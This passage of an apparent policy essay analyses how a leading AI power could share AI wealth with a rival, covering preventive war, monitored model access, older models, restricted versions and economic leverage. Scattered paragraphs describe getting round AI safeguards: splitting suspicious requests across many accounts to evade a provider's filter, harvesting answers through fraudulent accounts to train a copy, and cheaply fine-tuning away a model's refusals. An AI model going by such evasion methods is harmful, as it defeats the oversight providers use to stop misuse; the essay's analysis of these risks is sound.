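That chance depends on at least three beliefs. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The product is 15 per cent, so China waits. If a striking American success in submarine detection raises the first figure to 70 per cent, the product rises to 21 per cent and China attacks, even if submarines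 are in fact still safe. Powell's condition for preventive war, discussed earlier, depended on how far power was really about to shift, but here a mistaken belief about that shift is enough.

An attacker might also hope to keep the conflict small. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons, and expect the United States not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Leaders may also feel they have little time. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, notes that the Cold War superpowers took a long time to reach a fairly stable relationship, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

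Experts disagree sharply about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already face what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to bombing data centres. They hope the threat alone will deter such bids, and they recommend placing data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how each side would escalate. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

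In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Burdette and colleagues argue that such a war is unlikely. Karl Mueller, one of the co-authors, explains in a chapter for Perry World House that leaders with a motive to attack must also decide that force would solve their problem at an acceptable risk. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AI that a private company had developed.

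*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war. It also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack. This uncertainty might lead a cautious government to keep waiting, or a frightened one to attack early in case it had already missed its chance.

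History gives more support to Burdette and colleagues on open war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. No state is known to have started a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new weapon. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because a government can deny it and the victim may take months to notice. It might delay a rival's AI project without causing a war, or convince the rival that something worse was coming.

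### What deterrence leaves open

Nuclear weapons do not prevent all fighting between the states that have them. When neither side dares to start an all-out war, each may feel freer to start a small one, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in the 2025 conflict, though an Indian commander denied hitting a suspected nuclear site.

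Extra wealth can help in these smaller conflicts. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, but he guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, because drones and sensors can detect attackers crossing open ground. A state that falls far behind in ordinary weapons may rely more on nuclear threats, as NATO did when it faced larger Soviet armies in Europe. The richer side's extra arms could then make a crisis more dangerous without letting that side win.

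States can also spend AI income on other people's wars. The Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States later armed Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union. Since 2022, Western governments have sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons despite Russia's nuclear threats. In such wars the supplier's cities are fairly safe, so more money, more factories and better intelligence usually still bring a greater military advantage. Deterrence also leaves room for economic pressure, since a government is unlikely to risk nuclear war over a tariff or a cancelled software contract.

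States without nuclear weapons have the most to fear from a richer neighbour, unless an ally with nuclear weapons protects them. Azerbaijan used drones effectively in its war for Nagorno-Karabakh, where it faced no nuclear deterrent. Taiwan's security depends on whether the United States would fight for it, and Fearon thinks AI-guided missiles could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack. A deal that shares AI wealth between the United States and China could leave both safe from invasion while giving each more means to coerce third countries. Some of those countries might respond by building their own nuclear weapons.

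## Ways to share AI wealth without sharing weapons

A leader that has promised its rival a fifth of its AI income can keep that promise without giving cash to the rival's government. It could pay the rival's citizens directly, ship medicines, or let the rival's firms use an AI system that stays on the leader's own computers. Each of these restrictions makes the gift harder to turn into weapons, but usually makes it less useful for peaceful purposes too.

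The table starts with the forms that are hardest to convert into military force, but the order is rough. For instance, a narrow model that designs viruses would be more dangerous than an old general model that writes letters.

| What the leader shares | What blocks conversion | What defeats the block | What the block costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to citizens | The money bypasses the treasury | Higher taxes, or cuts in state benefits | Projects that only a government can build |
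| Earmarked funds | An outsider approves each purchase | Kickbacks, and savings elsewhere in the budget | Delay, and refusal of useful dual-use goods |
| Goods in kind | The goods have little military use | Resale, or savings on goods the state would have bought | Recipients may prefer something else |
| Narrow AI models | The model does one civilian task | A harmful version of the same task | Most of what a general model could do |
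| Monitored access to a general model | The provider can see and refuse requests | Disguised requests, and copying of the answers | The users' secrecy, and some legitimate work |
| Older general models | The leader has a better one | Tasks for which the old model is good enough | The extra output of the newest model |
| Model weights | Licence terms | Ignoring the terms | Almost nothing |

### Payments to citizens and earmarked funds

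*Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions possible payments to the citizens of other states. How well this keeps the money from becoming military power depends on the tax system. In the earlier example, China received a trillion dollars of AI income a year. If its government collects a quarter of national income in taxes and has a military burden of 1.7 per cent, it spends 6.8 per cent of its revenue on the armed forces. If the whole trillion went to the treasury and the government spent it like other revenue, the armed forces would get 68 billion dollars. If the money went to citizens, at about 700 dollars each, and the government taxed it like other income, the armed forces would get 17 billion.

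The government could get round this by cutting its own pensions and welfare. If it cut them by 300 billion dollars, its citizens would still be 700 billion better off before tax, and it could spend the savings on arms, though a pension cut is hard to hide. China's leaders might also refuse to let a foreign government provide income to 1.4 billion people. Dennis and colleagues note that outsiders who decide how to allocate money within a country can expect legitimate objections, especially when the sums are large.

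An earmarked fund goes through the government but lets an outsider control the spending. The largest such fund was the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, under which Iraq sold about 64 billion dollars of oil between 1996 and 2003. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and members of a Security Council committee could hold up Iraq's purchases. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had still raised about 1.8 billion dollars by demanding surcharges from oil buyers and kickbacks from suppliers.

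That is less than 3 cents for each dollar of oil, low compared with some estimates for ordinary foreign aid. Iraq made much more, about 11 billion dollars between 1991 and 2003, by smuggling oil outside the programme, often to neighbours whose trade the Security Council tolerated. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that the yearly budget of Iraq's arms-industry agency had reached about 500 million dollars by that year, mostly from illicit oil contracts. The team found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

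The controls also did a lot of harm to Iraq's civilian economy. By the middle of 2002, committee members, chiefly the United States, were holding up contracts worth more than $5 billion because the goods might have had military uses. Many of the contracts were for equipment that Iraq needed to repair its water and electricity supplies.

A smaller and stricter fund followed in 2023. As part of a prisoner exchange that September, the United States let Iran move $6 billion of its own oil earnings from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. The banks could pay only approved suppliers of food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, so the Iranian government would never handle the money. President Raisi said Iran would spend it wherever it was needed, and American critics argued that the money would help Iran pay for armed groups because money is fungible. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7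 October, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to stop the payments. Iran had not spent any of the money by then.

The restriction was therefore completely effective. In return for releasing its prisoners, Iran got American clemency for five Iranians but could not use the $6 billion. If a leader keeps the power to close an earmarked fund, the fund is very safe for the leader but a poor reward for a rival that has given up its own AI programme.

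### Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

Sharing wealth as goods works best when the goods are useful to civilians and nearly useless to an army. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States promised to arrange for North Korea to receive two nuclear power reactors, at an estimated cost of 4.6 billion dollars, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Heavy fuel oil burns in power stations and furnaces but not in the engines of tanks or aircraft. When American officials learned that North Korea had diverted some early shipments to industry, they had meters installed to track the oil.

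The reactors were light-water models, which are less convenient for making weapons than the graphite reactors North Korea already had. Light-water reactors still produce plutonium, though, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a critic who calls them "nuclear bomb starter kits".

For eight years North Korea made no plutonium at the frozen site. American officials had estimated that two larger reactors, which North Korea stopped building under the deal, could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which needed neither the oil nor the new reactors. After the United States confronted it in 2002, the oil shipments stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The United States had spent about $400 million, mostly on oil, and the other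 partners had spent most of the roughly $1.5 billion that went into the new reactors, which were never finished.

The suppliers had also fallen behind. They had aimed to complete the first reactor in 2003 but poured its first concrete only in August 2002, so each side could accuse the other of breaking its word. Little of what the suppliers provided seems to have helped North Korea build a bomb. Even if a leader chooses a gift that is almost impossible to convert to military use, a rival can still arm itself using other resources.

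### What happened to civilian nuclear technology

Knowledge and equipment are riskier to share than fuel oil. Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion.

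*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested whether such cases were typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers often regard as harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

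He later wrote a book on the subject. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, its cases include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. The suppliers hoped to strengthen friendships, weaken adversaries or secure oil. American help to Iran ended with the 1979 revolution, when Iran became an adversary but kept the knowledge it had gained.

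Miller reached almost the opposite conclusion. He found that states producing nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, had not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among the states that sought them, those with energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to succeed. He accepts that these programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but thinks political effects offset this. A state with an energy programme buys regularly from foreign firms, has large sites for spies to watch, and usually accepts inspections, so other states are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme. Such a state also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller's evidence for these explanations is preliminary, and he attributes the restraints largely to governments that feared proliferation and worked to prevent it.

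The two findings can be reconciled. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those that provided only training or research equipment, while Miller counted power programmes. A trained physicist is much harder to monitor than a power station and does not need foreign fuel. The suppliers' choices may also have inflated Fuhrmann's result. In another paper, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that states gave nuclear help to allies, to the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to other democracies. Some of those recipients probably had dangerous neighbours, which gave them a reason to want a bomb even without the help.

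Fuhrmann's result gives a leader sharing AI reason to be cautious about research results and training, which leave nothing to inspect. Miller's result is more encouraging about large, visible projects that need continuing supplies from abroad, such as a data centre that depends on foreign chips.

### Telling civilian from military use

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies by treaty but not others. Part of their answer is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Telling them apart is easier if the military version looks different, is developed differently, and turns up in different places, and if converting the civilian version takes a long time. When the two uses look alike, verifying a treaty requires closer inspection.

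The other part is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It affects how much inspection a state can tolerate. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about commercial secrets and many weapons the treaty does not cover.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
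|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range rockets since 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties that relied on each side's own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970: talks but no treaty |

A technology can move from one cell of the table to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the missile forces. The Soviets refused the inspections the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos. Space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites with a lot of surface equipment, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspectors.

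Civilian and military space technology proved hard to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but could not find a way to let the Soviets check. By the 1980s so many military and commercial activities relied on satellites that the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

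Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of them strongly supported their theory. However, they themselves rated both the technologies and the outcomes. Only five periods fall in the "dead zone", where military use is hard to recognise and the technology has many other uses. One of the five, biological technology since 1953, did produce a treaty, though it has no means of verification.

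They place AI in the dead zone, which seems right. Military and civilian models use the same chips and the same kind of training, and can share a data centre. New instructions can convert one into the other within hours. AI is also spreading through both armies and economies, and because an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing, it is likely to spread further than satellites did. A state that let inspectors look closely enough to rule out military use might reveal how its banks, laboratories and air defences work.

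Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but are more hopeful about projects to build superintelligence. These would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet have built the system into an economy. A state could keep its military computers elsewhere, so inspectors who visited the training site would learn little about its forces. On this view, a deal might limit what the rival trains while leaving it free to use existing AI. Katzke and Futerman admit such a deal would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

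### Sharing narrow models

Some technologies are so specialised that giving them away carries almost no risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the car maker Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let competitors use the design for free. They also argue that sharing technology can help poor countries in ways that money does not, since aid often comes with conditions that distort how recipients use it.

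A narrow AI model is the closest equivalent. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests models for health care or supply chain planning, because testers can examine a narrow model more thoroughly than a general one. Google DeepMind went further and published the answers of a narrow model, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Since 2022, anyone has been able to look up its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

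But a model built for a civilian task can also have military uses. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company described changing the scoring in a model that designed medicines so that it favored toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of these, and a state would still have needed chemists and a plant to do so. A model that plans deliveries to supermarkets could likewise plan deliveries to an army. A leader would have to examine each narrow model for military uses before sharing it.

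The larger problem is that a rival would probably not agree to stay out of the race in exchange for only a few specialised models. Most of the income that makes a fifth of AI wealth worth having would come from general systems that can do almost any mental work.

### Watching how the recipient uses a general model

Monitored access gives the recipient most of the economic value of a general model while the provider keeps the model itself. It also makes military use easier to recognise, because the provider can read requests, such as one to plan an air raid. From a satellite, a data centre doing military work may look identical to one doing civilian work.

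Many requests are less obvious. An engineer who asks how to stop a turbine blade from cracking may be working on an airliner or a fighter. Attackers can also lie about their purpose, as the spies who used Claude did.

A provider can do better by looking at many requests together. Suppose a military project needs 20 requests, each slightly suspicious, and an automatic filter flags 10 per cent of such requests and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If the provider investigates every account with at least two flags, it has a 61 per cent chance of catching the project, while investigating fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary accounts that make the same number of requests. But if the recipient spreads the project over 20 accounts, with one request from each, no account gets two flags from it. A deal between governments would therefore need a rule that users register under their real identities, and a way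 to enforce it.

The provider can also limit how much work it has to watch. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists slower responses and a cap on the number of copies running at once as possible controls. The work a recipient can divert before the provider cuts it off is roughly the number of copies times the time the provider takes to notice. If 1,000 copies work day and night for ten days, about as long as Anthropic took to trace the spying campaign, they do 240,000 hours of work, or as much as 120 engineers do in a year. 100,000 copies would do as much as 12,000 engineers. Noticing within a day would cut both figures by 90%. But a cap would also stop the recipient from running extra copies in an emergency such as an epidemic.

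Cutting off a user's access to a model does not take back the answers it has already given. The user keeps any missile design they obtained, and can use a large enough collection of answers to train another model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures. If the figures are right, the companies used monitored access to gain something closer to possession of Claude's capabilities.

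Better monitoring also makes the disclosure problem worse. To use the model, the recipient's firms and ministries have to send their designs, accounts and plans to computers in the leader's country. The leader would see into its rival's economy in exchange for providing AI labour. A Chinese car maker might accept this for translating manuals but not for designing its next battery, though the design work is worth far more.

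A neutral host might help if it ran an automatic filter that reported only violations. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' computing jobs to check that nobody is training a dangerous model, and that future chips could include adjustable limits on their own use. They caution that such chips still need much research. Until something like this works, monitored access helps the leader recognise military use mainly by reducing the recipient's privacy, and Vaynman and Volpe would expect a great power to resist that loss.

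### Older models and model weights

A leader could instead share general models more freely, but only after a delay. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best. This resembles Stafford and Trager's arrangement for passing on older discoveries.

At the British estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, a model that is 14 months old can handle cyber tasks about an eighth as long as the newest can. That gap protects the leader where the two sides' models compete directly, but it protects less well against uses that only require a certain level of ability. If the leader shared GPT-6 Astra a year after its release, the recipient would get a system that could break into a network like Zero Energy, however good the leader's newest model had become. The delay would be much more useful if power companies and banks spent that year finding and repairing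 the flaws Astra can exploit.

The economic cost of waiting is probably smaller than the military benefit in some fields and larger in others. A year-old model may be good enough for most accounting, but a drug company that uses one could lose every race for a patent.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include the open release of models among the ways to spread AI's benefits. An open model gives poor countries something that no supplier can withdraw, but no technical barrier stops users from converting it to military use, and its developer can only ask them not to. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and that a single outdated model hardly mattered to China, which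 was investing heavily in its own AI.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

### One model in two versions

AI companies already sell versions of their models with some capabilities restricted. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two different levels of safeguards. A company can therefore sell a model widely for economic uses and withhold some of its dangerous uses without building a weaker model.

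How much military value this removes depends on which uses the company allows. Suppose a model's uses fall into the following groups. The figures for how much each group contributes to the recipient are invented.

| Use | Share of economic value | Share of military value |
|---|---|---|
| Office work and teaching | 60% | 10% |
| Engineering and science | 35% | 50% |
| Openly dangerous work, such as attacking networks | 5% | 40% |

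If a model refused only openly dangerous work, the recipient would lose 40 per cent of its military value and 5 per cent of its economic value. If it also refused engineering and science, those losses would rise to 90 per cent and 40 per cent. Present safeguards are mostly of the first kind. They make it harder to use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but still allow people to use it to improve an engine, schedule factory work or translate documents, all of which can help an army.

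Even the less burdensome refusals have drawbacks. A bank needs an attacker's skills to test its own defences, so a recipient with only the public version may repair its networks more slowly than a state with the full one.

The restrictions also don't remove the model's abilities. The British testers worked with Astra's safeguards switched off, and the company that runs a model can switch them off for any customer. A leader that shares a restricted version with its rival keeps the unrestricted one. Sharing only the restricted version can limit what the rival converts into military power, but it doesn't limit the leader, whose four fifths of the income may be the greater danger to the balance of power.

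### A supplier against its own government

The rival might be reassured if private companies could stop the leader's government from using their models as weapons. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over the company's limits on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to 200 million dollars. It accepted most military and intelligence work but ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry.

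Anthropic refused in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

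Anthropic could refuse, and a court gave it some protection from punishment, but the company could not stop the government from buying a similar model elsewhere. Other companies had already relaxed their limits without a public fight. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use in January 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

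The limits Anthropic defended would also have done little to protect China. They protected Americans from surveillance and kept people involved in decisions to kill, but they allowed intelligence analysis, planning and most other uses that a foreign rival would fear. A supplier has a much stronger position when restricting a foreign customer, because its own government usually wants the restriction too.

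If neither inspectors nor suppliers can show how the leader uses its AI, the rival has to judge the leader by its actions. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to set rules for behaviour than to limit capabilities. A deal to share AI income could, for example, forbid attacks on power grids or interference with the systems that control nuclear weapons, and suspend the payments after a breach. Both sides could observe such acts without reading each other's code, although the source of a cyberattack is often uncertain. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state can respond only after the damage is done. A state may be able to tolerate that delay after a power cut, but not after a first strike that destroys its means to respond.

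## Economic leverage and the security of a dependent share

States have long used wealth to pressure each other without weapons, and threatening to cut off another country's AI services would be a new way to do this.

One way to apply economic pressure is to close a market. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine. The barley growers found other buyers, the winemakers lost most of their largest export market, and Australia did not give in. Withholding finance can work faster. In 1956 the United States refused to help Britain defend the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt, which it did within weeks.

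States can also use their firms' assets, or a supply bottleneck they control, as leverage. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of the firm's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Legal ownership did not protect the Chinese parent company from the Dutch government, but China had leverage because the last step of production took place on its territory.

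### Watching a network and cutting others off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe a kind of economic power that depends more on a state's place in a network than on the size of its market. Money, data and goods tend to flow through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which a few guards could observe everyone. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

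Their main example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system that a New York bank was building. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Governments have used this hub for their own purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

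Leaving a hub is hard because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up their own payment channel to keep some trade going. The channel completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

A state can use a hub in this way only if it has physical or legal control over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel its operators to cooperate. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off from it. They also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their account, since buyers can go elsewhere. AI services would give a provider this kind of power only if customers had no good substitute.

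### How often sanctions work

*The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases of sanctions between 1950 and 2023. Researchers behind the database have put the success rate at 30 to 50 per cent, according to Exel Magazine. They judge success largely by official statements and press reports, and governments tend to claim that their policies worked.

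Robert Pape argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that sanctions had succeeded much less often than an earlier study found. He re-examined the 40 successes that the study had counted among 115 cases and accepted only five. In many of the others, he thought, military force had decided the outcome, or the target had never conceded what the sanctions demanded.

Counting only imposed sanctions can also understate how well economic pressure works, because a target that gives in to a threat is never sanctioned. Suppose a state makes 100 threats and 40 targets give in. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those later concede. The sanctions succeed a third of the time, but economic pressure succeeds in 60 cases out of 100. The New York Times (2022) reports that a second database, which covers threats as well as sanctions up to 2005, suggests a higher success rate when both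 are counted. It also quotes the political scientist T. Clifton Morgan, who says that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more credible even if the target does not give in.

An AI provider could therefore have substantial influence without cutting anyone off. But sanctions work less well when the target cares intensely about the issue. The threat of sanctions did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. A dependent country might change its tariffs to keep its AI service, yet refuse to give up territory.

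### China's rare-earth licences

China has used its control of rare earths against a country with a larger economy and a stronger military. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describe most of the events.

| Date | What China did |
|---|---|
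| April 2025 | Required export licences for seven rare earths, after President Trump announced new tariffs |
| October 2025 | Added more elements, and controls on some industrial diamonds and battery technology |
| November 2025 | Paused the October measures for a year, after Trump met President Xi in South Korea |
| 9 November 2026 | Extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027 |
| 24 November 2026 | Extended a separate pause, on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January 2027 |

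The April licences had effects within weeks. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. Applicants complained that Chinese officials wanted confidential details about their products and customers, so the licences gave China information as well as control. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the October rules went further by covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American semiconductor rules already covered foreign products.

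In return for China easing the pressure, the United States reduced its new tariffs in the middle of 2025 and lifted recent limits on selling chip-design software to China. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) reports that the United States also held back an additional 100 per cent tariff under the November deal. How much the rare earths contributed is hard to say, because falling markets and pressure from American importers also gave Trump reasons to retreat. The dispute has not ended, and in late November 2026 Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

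China also kept its most useful controls. The April licence requirements still cover dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for both electric cars and missiles. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China still prohibits exports to American military users. A two-month pause lets China reconsider the terms six times a year, and a provider could renew a share of AI services in the same way.

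Restricting a supply that another country depends on gives that country a reason to find alternatives. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in an American rare-earth company and guaranteed it, for ten years, a price nearly twice the market rate. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep much of its leverage in the meantime.

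In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman write that the United States is discovering what it is like when others do to it what it did to them.

### When a country runs on another's AI

Suppose a country has an income of 100 without AI and 130 with an AI service from abroad. In the first year, losing the service would cost it 30, since its old staff and software are still there. Ten years later the clerks have retired, the old software no longer runs, and a sudden loss would push income down to 80 for a while. (The figures are invented.)

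| Situation | Income with the service | Income just after losing it | Loss the provider can threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| After ten years, no backup | 130 | 80 | 50 |
| After ten years, with a backup costing 5 a year | 125 | 115 | 10 |

The recipient is no richer in the tenth year than in the first, but the provider's power over it has grown by two thirds. Sharing AI this way can strengthen the provider even if nobody turns the AI into weapons. A backup, such as an open model on domestic computers, removes most of the danger for a small yearly cost. But a government under pressure to cut spending may be tempted to drop the backup because it seems useless until the country needs it.

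In July 2025, Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost access to its Microsoft email and other software after the European Union sanctioned it, although India had not. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service within days. A company that relied on an AI system for its engineering and accounts would have had more to lose from such an interruption, and courts may be less help if the provider's government orders the cut-off.

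American strategists discuss this leverage openly. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, recommends making other countries' access to American technology depend on whether they act in line with US security interests. It also warns that a rival with a large share of the world AI market could use other countries' dependence on it against them.

Customers who know of these recommendations can prepare for them. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes AI sovereignty as a fuzzy term for not becoming an economic hostage, and suggests that governments support open models to reduce their dependence on foreign companies. Its example is Vietnam, which combines a large domestic firm and research on local language models with foreign partnerships. A provider that threatens its customers will mostly lose them if open models stay close to the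 best ones, but the threat will be much stronger if the best models pull far ahead.

Some recipients can threaten the provider in return. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) points out that China needs Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia relies on minerals that China dominates. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain for better terms because it is a large market for American AI companies. Most poor countries have nothing similar to withhold. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this to global health, where poor countries provide biological samples for research but often go without the resulting vaccines and medicines.

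### A share that threatens or a share that can disappear

These dependencies lead to a dilemma for anyone who wants to share AI wealth with a rival:

1. If the recipient can turn its share into power, the share threatens the giver.
2. If the recipient cannot turn it into power, the giver can stop paying once it is strong enough to ignore the consequences.
3. So the giver has reason not to offer a share that converts, and the recipient has reason not to give up its own AI programme for a share that doesn't.

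Convertible shares do not always threaten the giver. States at peace have usually spent only a few cents of each extra dollar on arms, and some of what they buy, such as quieter submarines, mainly protects them. But such weapons do not help a recipient enforce a missed payment. For that, it needs a penalty it would actually use, such as refusing export licences or restarting its research. Such penalties can harm a giver that defaults without putting its survival at risk.

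Payments secured by economic leverage may not last, however. Suppose the leader would save 20 a year by ending its payments, but its rival would then withhold minerals, which would cost the leader 30 a year. The leader keeps paying. If AI then helps it find substitutes and the loss falls to 10, it no longer has a reason to pay. The leader's progress in AI can thus remove the leverage that secured the rival's share of the wealth from AI.

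The giver of a harmless share can stop future payments but cannot take back everything it has already given. Vaccinated people remain immune, and a new railway stays in place. Financial assets are much less secure. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of reserves that Russia's central bank held in their currencies. Most people would regard the invasion of Ukraine as a good reason for the freeze, but the case shows how little protection legal title to foreign assets gives in a serious conflict. Shares in the leader's AI companies would have the same weakness.

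A giver also needs a motive to withdraw the share. Optimists expect AI to make the leader so rich that it would hardly notice the payments. Whether they are right depends partly on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, giving up a fifth of income always lowers well-being by the same amount, however rich the leader becomes. Well-being may level off faster than that. If it equals −1/c, for instance, where c is income, giving up a fifth lowers it by 0.25/c, so a hundredfold rise in income makes the loss of well-being a hundred times smaller.

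Abundance helps more if the leader has some goodwill. Suppose the leader's income is 1,000 and the rival's is 1, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If the leader gives the rival's well-being 1 per cent of the weight it gives its own, it would give away about 9. This would make the rival about ten times richer and cost the leader less than 1 per cent of its income. With an income of only 10, the same leader would give nothing. Even with an income of 1,000, it would give away a fifth of that income only if it raised the weight to about 25 per cent.

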